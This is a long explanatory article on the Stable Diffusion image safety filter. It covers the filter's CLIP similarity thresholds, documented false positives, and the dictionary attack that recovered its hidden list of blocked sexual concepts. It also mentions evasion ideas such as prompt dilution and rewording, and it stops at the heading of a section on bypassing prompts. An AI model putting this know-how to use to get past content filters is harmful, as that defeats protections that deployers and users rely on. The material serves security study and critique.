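# Testing the safety filters of open text-to-image models by hand: methods, bypass rates and limits

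## Open image generators, their safety filters and testing by hand

A text-to-image model is a machine-learning system that produces an image from a written description, called a prompt. Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI released in August 2022, is an open model, meaning anyone can download its code and weights (the numbers it acquired in training) and run it on their own hardware. The release included a safety filter, a component that blocks prompts or images that break a content rule. This filter blocks images that resemble any concept on a fixed list, which the developers did not disclose. Researchers soon tested the filter by hand, writing prompts and looking at the results, and recovered the list. Others later measured how often hand-written prompts get past filters of this kind.

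### From prompt to image

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, a type of model that turns random noise into pictures. During training, the developers add noise to real images and the network learns to predict that noise. The trained network can then start from noise alone and produce a picture by removing a little noise at a time. Repeating this at full resolution takes a lot of computation. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, reduced the computation by running the process on a compressed version of the image and expanding it to full size only at the end.

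Hugging Face, which hosts Stable Diffusion's files, describes how the model generates an image in its guide *Stable Diffusion with Diffusers* (2022). A text encoder converts the prompt into a table of numbers with 77 rows and 768 columns. A random-number generator fills a grid of 64 by 64 cells with four values in each. The network uses the prompt's numbers to estimate the noise in the grid, and a scheduling routine removes part of that noise. After about 50 rounds, a decoder expands the grid into a picture of 512 by 512 pixels. Most of the computation is done on the grid, which holds 16,384 numbers, while the finished colour picture holds 48 times as many (786,432). According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, each image takes a few seconds on a consumer graphics card.

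The random starting grid comes from a value called the seed. The same prompt gives a different image on every run unless the user fixes the seed and keeps the other settings the same. The images vary because a prompt leaves nearly every detail open. "A dog in a park", for example, doesn't specify the breed or the distance from the camera, so the starting grid influences both.

If a filter examines images, it can block a prompt's output with one seed and allow it with another. With a filter that blocks dogs, one seed may give a close-up of a spaniel, which is blocked, and the next a brown speck on a distant lawn, which gets through. Testers therefore learn more about a prompt from its success rate over many seeds than from a single attempt. Other settings also change the picture, including the number of rounds and the "guidance scale", which controls how closely the image follows the prompt,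 so two testers who use the same prompt with different settings are sampling from different sets of images.

### CLIP, embeddings and cosine similarity

Stable Diffusion's filter blocks images that resemble certain concepts, and it measures that resemblance with CLIP, an OpenAI model. CLIP maps each text or image to a vector, called its embedding, in a shared space where matching texts and images lie close together.

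Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet, each with its accompanying text. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for texts. Each training step used a batch of 32,768 image-text pairs and adjusted both encoders to bring the embeddings of true pairs closer together. It also pushed apart the embeddings of more than a billion wrong pairings, each matching one image with another image's text. This method didn't require a predefined list of categories. The embedding of a dog photograph ends up near that of the words "a photo of a dog" because pictures of dogs tend to appear online beside text about dogs.

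Closeness here means cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For vectors *u* and *v* it is

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

where the top of the fraction is the dot product (multiply the vectors entry by entry and add up the results) and the bottom is the product of their lengths. The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they stand at a right angle and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

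In a two-dimensional example with invented numbers, the word "dog" has the embedding (3, 4), a photograph of a dog has (4, 3) and a photograph of a teapot has (4, −3). Each vector has length 5. The dot product of the word and the dog photograph is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24, so their cosine similarity is 24/(5×5) = 0.96. For the word and the teapot photograph, the dot product is 3×4 − 4×3 = 0, so the similarity is also 0. A filter with a threshold of 0.9 would block the dog photograph and pass the teapot photograph. The length of a vector doesn't affect the similarity. If the dog photograph had the embedding (8, 6), which is twice as long and in the same direction, its similarity to the word would still be 0.96. Real CLIP embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but the arithmetic is the same.

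Stable Diffusion uses CLIP twice. CLIP's text encoder converts the prompt into numbers at the start, and its image encoder converts the finished picture into an embedding for the safety filter.

### Where a filter can sit

Yang, Hui and colleagues (2023) found no existing classification of safety filters for text-to-image models, so in *SneakyPrompt* they classified filters by whether they check the text, check the image, or compare the two. They altered Stable Diffusion's filter to block dogs and cats so that their illustrations would not show readers the material it normally blocks.

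A text-based filter checks the prompt. It may look for words on a list, measure how close the prompt's embedding is to those words, or use a classifier to sort prompts into acceptable and unacceptable. It can save computation by refusing a request before the model generates an image, but it can't check the image itself. If a filter is meant to block pictures of dogs, for example, the prompt "a loyal companion fetching a stick" will probably still produce one because it doesn't contain the word "dog", and a crude word list will block a request for a hot dog stand.

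An image-based filter checks the output, typically with a classifier that its developers trained on labelled pictures. It doesn't use the prompt, so it can catch a dog requested as "a loyal companion" as easily as one requested by name. However, it can run only after the model has finished the image, and its accuracy depends on the examples in its training set. If those were all photographs, the filter might well miss a dog in a woodcut.

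Yang and colleagues put Stable Diffusion's filter in their third category, text-image-based filters, because it compares the CLIP embedding of each generated image with the CLIP embeddings of 17 texts. The label can mislead, because those texts are fixed in advance and the filter does not use the user's prompt. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, the first detailed study of the filter, describe it simply as a check on the image after generation. That description is more useful to a tester, since the texts only define the categories the image is checked against. Yang and colleagues' category also includes classifiers that take a text embedding and an image embedding together, and such a filter could take the prompt into account.

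When categories are written as words, a developer can block dogs with just the word "dog" and a threshold, whereas an ordinary classifier would need thousands of labelled pictures. But a single vector must represent the whole image, and closeness in CLIP's space reflects how people caption pictures on the internet, which does not always match what the pictures show. The engineer Vicki Boykis had this problem with a harmless request, and reports in *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter* that she got a black square instead of the dolphins she expected. She could only guess which concept the picture had come too close to.

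A hosted service can use filters at several points at once. Rando and colleagues suggest that filtering the prompt, as OpenAI did for its image generator DALL·E, makes it harder to get round the rules by rewording.

### Open models and hosted services

A hosted service gives people access to a model only through its provider's website or programming interface. When Stable Diffusion appeared, DALL·E and Midjourney were both hosted services, and outsiders could not inspect their code. By contrast, Willison (2022) wrote in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* that Stability AI "released the whole thing". The distinction is about access, so one model can be offered both ways. Stability AI also ran Stable Diffusion as a hosted service called DreamStudio.

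A tester can learn more about a safety filter when the model is open. On a hosted service, the tester sends a prompt and gets back an image or a refusal, cannot see the embeddings in between, and often pays for each attempt. With an open model, the tester can read the filter's code, run it on any picture and see the similarity scores. All the work on recovering Stable Diffusion's list depended on this access.

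The same openness makes the filter optional. It is a separate program, which CompVis, the university research group behind the model's method, published apart from the weights. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes it as "included by default" and adds that users can adjust its parameters. Boykis writes that the version people download to their own machines has no safety filter, but the project's README, as committed by Esser (2022) in *Release under CreativeML Open RAIL M License*, lists a safety checker as part of the standard script for making images. The README is the better authority on what the developers shipped. Boykis is partly right, though, because the weights alone filter nothing, and images are checked only if the surrounding software runs the checker. The configuration of a later version, Stable Diffusion 2.1, did not include a checker, according to a reply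 on Hugging Face's forum in samulik's thread *How to enable safety checker in stable-diffusion-2-1 pipeline?*, so the user would have to add it.

Anyone who runs an open model can leave out its filter, in which case a bypass rate has no bearing on what they can produce. Tests of the filter concern applications that keep it on, such as a website or phone app whose developer took the default package and expects it to stop certain images from reaching users. The README that Esser committed permits commercial use but advises against building services or products on the weights "without additional safety mechanisms and considerations". The model card (the document that describes a model's intended uses and limits) gives the adult material in the training data as one reason.

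The licence is the other restraint on people who run the model themselves. It forbids, among other things, unlawful uses, harassment and the exploitation of minors, and anyone who redistributes the model must impose the same restrictions. The licence is legally binding but does not technically limit the images the model can make.

### Manual red-teaming

The term red-teaming comes from security work, where an organisation authorises a group to play the attacker and test its defences. In manual red-teaming of a text-to-image model, people write prompts to look for failures and judge the results themselves. In automated search, a program does most of this work. For example, SneakyPrompt, a system by Yang and colleagues, takes a prompt that the filter blocks, replaces words in it, queries the model and uses the outcome to choose the next replacement. A person understands what words and pictures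 mean and can explain why a prompt worked, but a program can make far more attempts.

### The release of Stable Diffusion in August 2022

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in two stages. Rando and colleagues date the first announcement to 10 August 2022. At that point, only researchers who requested the weights could get them, and the terms forbade passing them on. Just over a thousand people received them, according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (18 August 2022). According to the same article, the model lacked the filters DALL·E 2 used to block images of public figures and content that OpenAI considered too toxic.

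Rando and colleagues found that a developer added the safety filter to the project's code three days before the public release, which would be 19 August. The file history on Hugging Face, where CompVis published the model, shows that the filter's weights were uploaded on 20 August. These dates are broadly consistent, since the first is for the code and the second is for the weights the code needs. Stability AI made the model available for anyone to download on 22 August, 12 days after the first announcement.

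A staged release is supposed to let a small group find problems before the public encounters them. Stability AI said it had used the interval this way and had drawn on data from its beta tests, in which more than 10,000 people were making 1.7 million images a day. Rando and colleagues also favour staged releases, but they object that the researchers with early access had no filter to examine for most of the 12 days. Three days is very little time for outsiders to test a component that application developers were about to rely on.

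The release also did not explain the filter. CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* has "More information needed" where the description should be, and the public code contained the blocked concepts only as embeddings, which are lists of numbers, without the words that had produced them.

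## How the Stable Diffusion filter decides what to block

Stable Diffusion's filter compares each finished picture with 17 texts, called sensitive concepts. If the picture is too close to any of them, the filter replaces it with a black square. The filter also stores three "special care" concepts, which can't block a picture but make the filter slightly stricter. The developers published this procedure only as code, and Rando and colleagues described it after reading that code. Anyone can check their description against the code, and it matches except for an error in the pseudocode. *Espresso* (Das, Duddu and colleagues, 2024) is therefore too cautious in treating the description as a hypothesis about a design that isn't public.

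### The steps

For each picture, the software does the following:

1. It rescales the pixel values to match the statistics of CLIP's training images.
2. CLIP's image encoder, in the version called ViT-L/14, converts the picture into an embedding of 768 numbers.
3. The filter computes the cosine similarity between this embedding and each of the three special care concepts, all of which denote children. If any similarity exceeds that concept's threshold, the filter lowers all the thresholds in the next step by 0.01.
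4. The filter computes the cosine similarity between the embedding and each of the 17 sensitive concepts, all of which turned out to be sexual.
5. If any of these 17 similarities exceeds its threshold, the software sets every pixel to zero, which makes the picture black. It also prints a warning that suggests another prompt or seed.

In symbols, let *x* be the picture's embedding, *c*₁ to *c*₁₇ the sensitive concepts with thresholds *t*₁ to *t*₁₇, and *s*₁ to *s*₃ the special care concepts with thresholds *u*₁ to *u*₃. The adjustment *a* is

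$$a = \begin{cases} 0.01 & \text{if } \cos(x, s_j) > u_j \text{ for at least one } j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and the filter blocks the picture if

$$\cos(x, c_i) - t_i + a > 0 \quad \text{for at least one } i.$$

The Hugging Face (2023) code rounds each of these scores to three decimal places before checking whether it is above zero, so a picture that exceeds a threshold by less than 0.0005 passes. A second version of the check in the same file, for models in the ONNX format, skips the rounding, so the two versions can give different results for a picture just above the threshold. The function that compares embeddings is named "cosine_distance" but computes similarity, so a higher value means a closer match.

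Of the thresholds for the sensitive concepts, one is 0.18, nine are 0.19, one is 0.20, five are 0.21 and one is 0.22. The special care concepts have thresholds of 0.19, 0.20 and 0.22. A lower threshold is stricter because a weaker resemblance exceeds it.

Values this low can still indicate resemblance because CLIP's training only pushed each image closer to its own caption than to other captions, which doesn't require a high similarity even for a good match. A cosine of 0.20 corresponds to an angle of about 78 degrees, close to a right angle. The number has no meaning by itself, so somebody has to choose the cut-off for each concept. The contributor natolambert, in *Add safety module functionality to readme*, calls these cut-offs "hand-engineered". His text, which became part of Stable Diffusion's model card, also describes the filter as comparing class probabilities, but the code doesn't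 compute any. It computes a similarity for each blocked concept, without checking whether a harmless description would fit the picture better.

The developers did not publish evidence that they chose good cut-offs. CompVis left the fields for test data, metrics and results blank in the filter's model card.

### The special care adjustment

A match with a special care concept affects the filter's decision only if the picture was already close to a sensitive concept.

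For example, a filter could block images of dogs and be stricter about dogs in kitchens. Its only sensitive concept would be "dog" and its only special care concept would be "kitchen", each with a threshold of 0.20. The similarities below are invented.

| Picture | Similarity to "kitchen" | Similarity to "dog" | Threshold for "dog" after adjustment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog far away on a lawn | 0.12 | 0.195 | 0.20 | Passes |
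| Dog at the back of a kitchen | 0.23 | 0.195 | 0.19 | Blocked |
| Empty kitchen | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.19 | Passes |
| Close-up of a spaniel on a lawn | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.20 | Blocked |

The first two pictures both have a similarity score of 0.195 for "dog". The lawn picture's score is below the threshold of 0.20. For the kitchen picture, the threshold falls to 0.19, so the filter blocks it.

Rando and colleagues describe this correctly in their main text, but the pseudocode in their appendix reverses the condition. It sets the adjustment to 0 when a picture matches a special care concept and to 0.01 when it doesn't. Under that rule, the filter would block the distant dog on the lawn and pass the one in the kitchen. The pseudocode also resets the adjustment for each special care concept, so the third result would overwrite the first two.

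In Hugging Face's code, the adjustment starts at 0 for every picture, changes to 0.01 at the first special care match and stays there until the filter finishes checking that picture. The lines Boykis copied from the code in 2022 work the same way, so a later correction to the software doesn't explain why the pseudocode differs. The pseudocode is wrong, and anyone who reimplements the filter should follow the code.

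The adjustment is small, widening the blocked region by about 0.6 of a degree around a threshold of 0.20. It changes the outcome only for pictures that come within 0.01 of a sensitive concept's threshold without reaching it. It's also the same for every match, so a picture that barely matches one special care concept gets the same 0.01 as one that strongly matches all three.

According to a comment in the code, raising the adjustment's starting value makes the filter stricter but also makes it block more harmless images. However, a special care match sets the adjustment to 0.01 instead of adding 0.01 to its current value. If a developer starts at 0.03, a match therefore reduces the adjustment to 0.01, and the filter becomes more lenient with the pictures that should get stricter treatment. In the ONNX version, the starting value affects only the comparison with the special care concepts,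 so raising it has no effect on most other pictures. A developer who wants a stricter filter would also have to change how the code applies the adjustment.

### Harmless images that the filter blocks

Rando and colleagues found some false positives (harmless images that the filter blocks), though they did not search for them systematically. They asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit and ran the prompt with different seeds. The filter blocked 8 of 15 images, although none was explicit. When they replaced his name with "Joe Biden", "Penelope Cruz", "a man" or "a woman", the filter blocked none of the images.

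Swimwear can't be the whole explanation, because the other prompts included it too. The blocked examples in the paper all came too close to "nsfw" (not safe for work), a label that people attach to many kinds of material. Rando and colleagues attribute this to unexpected associations in CLIP's embedding space, which they say can make a filter unfair to particular people. If someone's pictures often appear online near such labels, the filter might place any picture of that person close to those labels, whatever it shows. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

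With only fifteen images, the true blocking rate for that prompt could also plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 79%. The paper doesn't give the number of images for the other names. The test is decent evidence that a name can change the filter's decision, but it doesn't show how many people this affects.

The filter also blocked abstract images that the Twitter user Hannu Töyrylä shared. These matched a special care concept as well as sensitive ones, so the filter applied its stricter thresholds even though the images showed no children. These images and Boykis's blocked dolphin pictures show that false positives aren't limited to pictures of people.

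*Evaluating a Synthetic Image Dataset Generated with Stable Diffusion* (Stöckl, 2022) provides a larger count. Stöckl wanted to know which objects Stable Diffusion can draw, and took his prompts from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning and defines each meaning. He collected all 26,204 noun meanings that fall under the entry for "object", used each definition as a prompt, and generated ten images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4. The 262,040 images took about six seconds each, or more than 18 days in total on one graphics card.

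The filter blacked out 4,620 of these images, or 1.76%. Some were clearly mistakes, such as Stöckl's example of "system clock", the component that times a computer's operations. But the filter was right to block some of the others, because WordNet also contains vulgar and sexual terms. Stöckl didn't count the two kinds separately, so false positives made up at most 1.76% of his images.

The low overall false-positive rate may not carry over to an ordinary application. Few people write prompts like dictionary definitions (the one for "dog" mentions the genus *Canis* and descent from the common wolf), and an app for beach portraits would probably have more false positives than one for drawing furniture. The low overall rate is also consistent with the filter blocking 8 of the 15 images, because a filter can be right about most subjects and still fail badly on a few.

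How much a false positive matters depends on how the filter is used. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski (2023) did not use the filter to measure inappropriate content in experiments because of its high false positive rate, but considered it suitable for warning users and hiding possibly inappropriate images. This distinction is reasonable because a user who gets a black square by mistake can try again, while a researcher who counts that square as a harmful image will overcount harmful images.

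Users who get a black square don't learn why, because the code records which concepts a picture matched but passes on only a yes or no. When natolambert added a description of the filter to the model card, another user asked for at least broad hints about what it detects, so that people could tell whether it was hiding too much. Rando and colleagues later released a notebook (a small program that runs in a web browser) that shows which concepts any picture matches.

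### What a list of text embeddings cannot express

The filter checks each sensitive concept separately and blocks a picture if any one of them matches. This makes it hard to write an exception, such as blocking dogs but allowing guide dogs. Adding "guide dog" to the list would only make the filter block more guide dogs, because the list has no entries for acceptable things. Only the special care concepts affect other concepts, and they can only lower every threshold by the same amount.

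Stable Diffusion's fixed list also has no concept for violence, and the special care mechanism doesn't make up for this. If a violent picture shows a child, the mechanism only applies stricter thresholds for sexual content.

The filter uses one embedding for the whole picture, so it can't apply a rule to just one part. A busy street with a dog in the corner may be much further from the word "dog" than a close-up of a dog. Prompt dilution exploits this by adding unrelated detail to a prompt.

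Some rules depend on facts that aren't in the picture. The misuse section of Stable Diffusion's model card, which Boykis reproduces, includes impersonating people without their consent and sharing copyrighted material in violation of its terms of use. Two identical portraits have identical embeddings even if the subject agreed to only one of them. A filter that uses only the image as input can't enforce such rules, whether or not it relies on a list.

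Das and colleagues' filter addresses some of these problems by comparing each picture with an acceptable concept as well as an unacceptable one. In the dog example, it might check whether the picture is closer to "a dog on a lawn" or "an empty lawn". They argue that an attacker can evade a filter with only blocked concepts by moving a picture's embedding away from those concepts in any direction, whereas evading theirs requires moving it towards the acceptable concept. They also train CLIP further to separate the two descriptions.

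In their own tests on eleven concepts, about 5% of ordinary attempts and 4% of attempts with purpose-built evasive prompts still produced the unacceptable concept, as measured with CLIP. That is promising, but the developer has to choose a suitable acceptable concept for every blocked one, which is easy for "a dog on a lawn" but much harder for a broad label such as "nsfw".

A developer can also train a classifier on CLIP's image embeddings. Das and colleagues describe one called Unsafe Diffusion, which has separate outputs for nude, violent, disturbing, hateful and political images. Such a classifier can learn from examples what a single word doesn't capture, but Das and colleagues object that it needs a lot of training data for each category.

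### What current open models ship with

Boykis expected the list of 17 concepts to grow very long. The documentation for later open models describes other safeguards instead, mainly filtering the training data and training the finished model further.

The concept list is still available with Stable Diffusion 1.4. CompVis' *stable-diffusion-v1-4* page includes a separate 1.22-gigabyte file for the filter, nearly all of which is CLIP's image encoder. The list contains 20 embeddings of 768 numbers each (15,360 numbers in total) and 20 thresholds.

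Later versions of Stable Diffusion dropped the filter from the standard package. Hugging Face's standard software for SDXL, a larger model that followed Stable Diffusion 2.1, also left it out, according to a reply in the forum thread *SDXL Safety Checker*. The reply explains how to add the old filter, which works because the filter needs only a finished picture. A participant in samulik's thread noted that the filter doesn't appear to be tied to any particular version of Stable Diffusion.

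Stability AI's *Stable Safety* page says the company now removes unsafe images from the training data for the versions of Stable Diffusion that it develops alone. It also filters prompts and outputs in its hosted applications and APIs. Someone who downloads an open model can't undo the effects of data filtering as easily as they can switch off a separate filter program, but the company claims only that data filtering helps to prevent harmful images.

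Black Forest Labs, another developer of open image models, includes filters in the repository for its 32-billion-parameter model FLUX.2-dev. According to the *FLUX.2-dev* model card, these filters check both the input and the output for sexual and other "not safe for work" content and for material that infringes intellectual property. The licence requires anyone who uses the model to run filters or review images manually, and the company may check known deployers at random. Stable Diffusion's README only recommended such safeguards.

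Black Forest Labs also filtered FLUX.2's training data and fine-tuned the model to suppress certain concepts. Before release, it had outside evaluators try about 2,800 prompts for sexual images of children and non-consensual intimate images. The company reports that FLUX.2 [dev] resisted these prompts better than leading open models did. Its *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) presents third-party results as early support for these measures. Both accounts come from the developer, and the evaluation tested the model itself, not the accuracy of the separate filters.

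The FLUX.2 model card also doesn't explain how the filters decide what to block. They could use classifiers, a list of concepts or something else, so the card doesn't show whether FLUX.2 still relies on a list like Stable Diffusion's.

In its model card for *flux.2-klein-4b*, a smaller model in the same family, NVIDIA tells users to add content filtering, abuse monitoring and access controls themselves. It refers them to its Cosmos guardrail, which runs checks before and after generation.

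Stable Diffusion 1 is thus the only one of these models with a documented concept list, but there are other open models. In June 2026, the top three open models on Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, which ranks models by users' votes in blind comparisons, were Cosmos3-Super-Text2Image, HiDream-O1-Image-Dev and ERNIE Image. We can't infer from the safeguards in Stable Diffusion and FLUX.2 whether or how those three filter images.

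## How the hidden list of blocked concepts was recovered

Anyone who downloaded Stable Diffusion's filter got the embeddings of its 20 concepts but not the words they encode. Rando and colleagues ran a long list of candidate words through CLIP and looked for embeddings that matched the stored ones. They found the exact text of 17 concepts and close guesses for the other three.

### Why embeddings hide short phrases poorly

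Rando and colleagues compare the stored embeddings to password hashes. A hash is a code that is easy to compute from a password but impractical to reverse. A website can store the hash instead of the password and check a login by hashing what the user types and comparing the two codes. A thief who steals the hashes can hash a long list of likely passwords and look for matches.

This is called a dictionary attack, and it works because people choose predictable passwords. In 1979, Robert Morris and Ken Thompson described a collection of 3,289 passwords, and a dictionary search found about a third of them, according to GeodSoft. Ten years later, Daniel Klein cracked 24% of his sample with a small dictionary, according to Schneier on Security's *MySpace Passwords Aren't So Dumb* (2006).

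The filter's concepts were even easier to guess than most passwords. A list of blocked concepts probably consists of short English words for things people object to, whereas a password can be any string of characters. The embeddings were also in a public file, so nobody could limit the number of guesses.

An attacker can also recognize near misses, because CLIP tends to place texts with similar meanings close together. The similarity score of a wrong guess therefore shows roughly how far off it is. With a good hash function, the attacker would learn only that the guess was wrong, since even "spaniel" and "spaniels" get unrelated codes.

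### The dictionary attack

The attack works only with the encoder that produced the stored embeddings, because different encoders give different vectors for the same word. The filter's documentation didn't name the encoder at the time. Rando and colleagues identified it from unmerged commits, which are proposed code changes that the project hasn't yet accepted. It was the ViT-L/14 version of CLIP, which OpenAI had published.

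They could probably have worked this out without the commits. The stored embeddings have 768 numbers each, and the code in *CLIP based NSFW Detector* (Schuhmann, 2022) gives that length for ViT-L/14 and 512 for ViT-B/32, another version of CLIP. Stable Diffusion also uses ViT-L/14 to read prompts, according to its model card. An attacker could have tried that encoder first, and an exact match would have confirmed the choice.

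For their dictionary, Rando and colleagues combined five lists:

- the 10,000 most common English words
- two lists of offensive words
- a list of names for body parts
- the names of all forums on Reddit with more than 50,000 users

The forum names were probably useful because they include internet slang that an ordinary dictionary leaves out.

The program calculated each word's embedding and its cosine similarity to each stored embedding. A similarity of 1 meant that the word was the hidden concept. For concepts without an exact match, the program recorded the ten most similar words, which the researchers used to guess phrases by hand. The automatic part took about a minute on one graphics card, which cloud providers rented out for less than a dollar (presumably per hour).

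Suppose a filter blocks dogs and its three hidden concepts are "spaniel", "guide dog" and "little puppy". The similarities below are invented.

| Candidate | Similarity to concept 1 | Similarity to concept 2 | Similarity to concept 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| spaniel | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| dog | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| guide | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| puppy | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| guide dog (guessed by hand) | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
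| small puppy (guessed by hand) | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.96 |

The word list identifies the first concept immediately. For the second, "dog" and "guide" both score highly, so the tester tries them together and gets an exact match, which scores 1. For the third, "small puppy" scores higher than "puppy" alone but doesn't reach 1. The tester knows that the concept relates to young dogs but doesn't have the exact words.

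The real attack had a similar pattern. Of the 20 concepts, Rando and colleagues recovered all 13 single words (counting "18+" as a word) and four of the seven two-word phrases.

A longer search could probably have found the remaining three phrases. Testing the dictionary of at least 10,000 words took about a minute, so testing all 100 million ordered pairs of 10,000 common words would take about a week at that speed. The missing phrases consist of ordinary words that such a search would probably have included.

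An exhaustive search would have been impractical for longer phrases, but other methods can recover a text from its embedding. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and Shmatikov, 2023) introduced Vec2Text, which starts with a draft, compares the draft's embedding with the target embedding and uses the difference to correct the draft. Vec2Text needs a separate model for each encoder, trained on 5 million pairs of texts and embeddings. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) presents ZSinvert, which uses one correction model for all encoders.

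In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) tested Vec2Text on texts of 60 to 80 characters, with 800 samples in each of five categories. On embeddings from the commercial encoder text-embedding-3-small, it recovered 24.5% of general instructions and 47.4% of health-related ones word for word, ignoring capitalization. These rates may not apply to CLIP, which the study did not test, but they suggest that a developer can't rely on longer phrases to keep a list secret.

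### What the list contains

All 17 sensitive concepts concern nudity or sex. Six refer to body parts, three to nudity in general and three to sex. The other five are labels for adult material, such as "nsfw", "uncensored" and "explicit content". The three special care concepts are "young girl", "young child" and "little girl".

Rando and colleagues matched 15 of the 17 sensitive concepts exactly. Their best guesses for the other two had similarities of 0.93 and 0.95 to the stored embeddings. They also matched two of the three special care concepts exactly, and their guess for the third, "small girl", had a similarity of 0.94.

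The paper calls its two inexact matches for sensitive concepts "near-perfect", which is too generous for one of them. The guess was "naked person", with a similarity of 0.93, but the actual phrase refers to a child. That guess missed the most important part of the phrase's meaning, since no other concept among the 17 sensitive ones refers to a child. The other two inexact guesses were much better. One had the right body part but lacked the word "visible", and the other had "small" instead of "little".

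None of the blocked concepts concerns violence, gore or hatred. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* lists eight kinds of misuse, including "representations of egregious violence and gore", but the filter's concepts match only one of them, sexual content shown to people who haven't consented to see it. CompVis took the list from the model card of another image generator, DALL-E Mini, so it wasn't written as a specification for the filter. Still, a developer who read the card and saw that the software included a "safety checker" could easily have expected it to block more than sexual content.

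At least one user seems to have expected this. When natolambert proposed a description of the filter for the model card, the user who asked for hints wanted to know what the filter detected "besides nudity".

The list also helped Boykis narrow down why the filter had blocked her picture of dolphins. The picture must have come too close to one of the sexual terms.

### Confirmation from a LAION repository

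After Rando and colleagues released their paper, someone told them that the list was already public in plain text. It was in a settings file in a repository belonging to LAION, the organisation behind Stable Diffusion's training data. The three phrases they had missed come from this file.

The file was hard to find because nothing linked to it or identified it as the source of Stable Diffusion's filter. The repository's main page doesn't mention Stable Diffusion and describes a different detector. There, Schuhmann presents a small classifier that takes an image's CLIP embedding and returns a number from 0 to 1, where 1 means "not safe for work".

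The file is good evidence for the three missing phrases, which anyone can check by encoding each one and comparing it with the stored embedding. The stored embeddings already confirm the 17 exact matches without outside evidence.

However, the file has five special concepts, while the filter has three. Rando and colleagues don't explain the difference. LAION may have written the file for another version or purpose. The stored embeddings are therefore better evidence of what the filter checks.

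The final version of the paper still has the old guesses in its table and gives the correct phrases only in the text above it. One of the guesses repeats a word that appears elsewhere in the table as an exact match. Anyone who copies the table will therefore get a list with one duplicate and three wrong phrases.

### What the figure of 15 out of 17 measures

Rando and colleagues recovered 15 of the 17 sensitive concepts (88%). This percentage doesn't measure the share of blocked pictures those 15 concepts account for, because some concepts may block far more pictures than others. In the dog filter example, "spaniel" is one of three concepts, but it could account for 90% of the blocked pictures if people mostly ask for spaniels.

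The concepts also overlap. For example, some of the blocked swimsuit pictures matched "uncensored" or "18+" as well as "nsfw". Removing one concept from the list might therefore change few decisions, because another would often block the same picture. To measure how much each concept contributes to the blocking, a researcher would have to run the filter on many pictures and record every match.

The figure isn't a bypass rate either, because a tester could know all 17 phrases without knowing how often a prompt gets past the filter.

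### The argument over secrecy

The developers gave two reasons for hiding the words. natolambert wrote in the model card that the concepts were "intentionally hidden to reduce the likelihood of reverse-engineering this filter". When Rando and colleagues shared their findings with the Stable Diffusion team and the people who had integrated the model into Hugging Face's software, they were told the aim was to spare users from explicit terms. Both may be true, since several people worked on the filter.

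The first reason is weak because the attack took so little time. Hiding the words also does little to stop people from evading the filter. Someone with the open model can calculate a picture's similarity to every stored embedding without knowing what any of them means. Prompt dilution doesn't require knowing the list either.

The second reason is better, and Rando and colleagues accept it as valid, though they think the disadvantages of secrecy outweigh it. The list does contain crude words that some users would rather not see. But one sentence explaining that the filter checks only for nudity and sex would have let application developers know they needed another way to filter violence, without showing readers those words.

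Rando and colleagues base their argument for openness on Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule in computer security that the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published in 1883. Under this principle, a system should remain secure even if an opponent knows everything about it except the key. A secret design may leak, and outsiders can't help fix flaws in a design they can't see.

The analogy with cryptography is imperfect because a filter has no key. An encryption method can be completely public because its users rely on a long random key, which they can replace if someone discovers it. A filter's list is short and guessable, and its developers can't replace it in copies that people have downloaded. Publishing a weak filter's rules could also help people evade it, but mainly on a hosted service, where outsiders can't calculate the scores themselves.

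Secrecy also makes it harder to tell whether a filter has some other purpose. Rando and colleagues warn that developers could use hidden concepts for censorship. For example, a developer could add the embedding of a political slogan to the list, and users would see only another 768 numbers. They also criticize OpenAI for describing DALL·E's filter in general terms without publishing the exact concepts it blocked.

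The researchers recommend that developers document their filters and publish a regularly updated account of known weaknesses, similar to public databases of software vulnerabilities. They also want developers to have a security policy and a dedicated contact for people who find flaws. Stability AI's website had no procedure for reporting vulnerabilities, so the researchers sent their findings to a general "info@" address. The developers who received them acknowledged that the filter was far from perfect.

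### Documentation in later releases

The original filter's documentation has improved only slightly. A June 2026 copy of CompVis' model card for the filter includes the version of CLIP it uses, which Rando and colleagues had to find in unmerged code, but the card still doesn't list the blocked concepts or a contact. A February 2026 copy of the model card for Stable Diffusion 1.4 still includes natolambert's sentence about hiding the concepts, more than three years after the list became public.

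At least one program based on the original model is more open about the content it is meant to avoid. Hugging Face's *Safe Stable Diffusion* documents a version that uses Schramowski's method, which steers the model away from a written description of unwanted content while it generates a picture. The software returns that description as readable text along with the picture, but it still reports the old filter's decision only as a yes or no.

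Stable Diffusion 2.1 came without the filter, and some users who tried to add it had trouble telling whether they had succeeded. In samulik's forum thread, one user kept getting "None" instead of a decision from the filter, and eventually traced the problem to an outdated version of the software. FLUX.2's model card lists the kinds of content its filters check for, which is the sort of broad description that the user in natolambert's thread had asked for.

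Researchers now use the recovered concepts openly. Poppi (2025) describes CLIP-Distance, a classifier that compares images with the 17 phrases, and lists it alongside other detectors of unsafe images such as NudeNet and Q16.

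## What hand-written prompts got past the filter, and why

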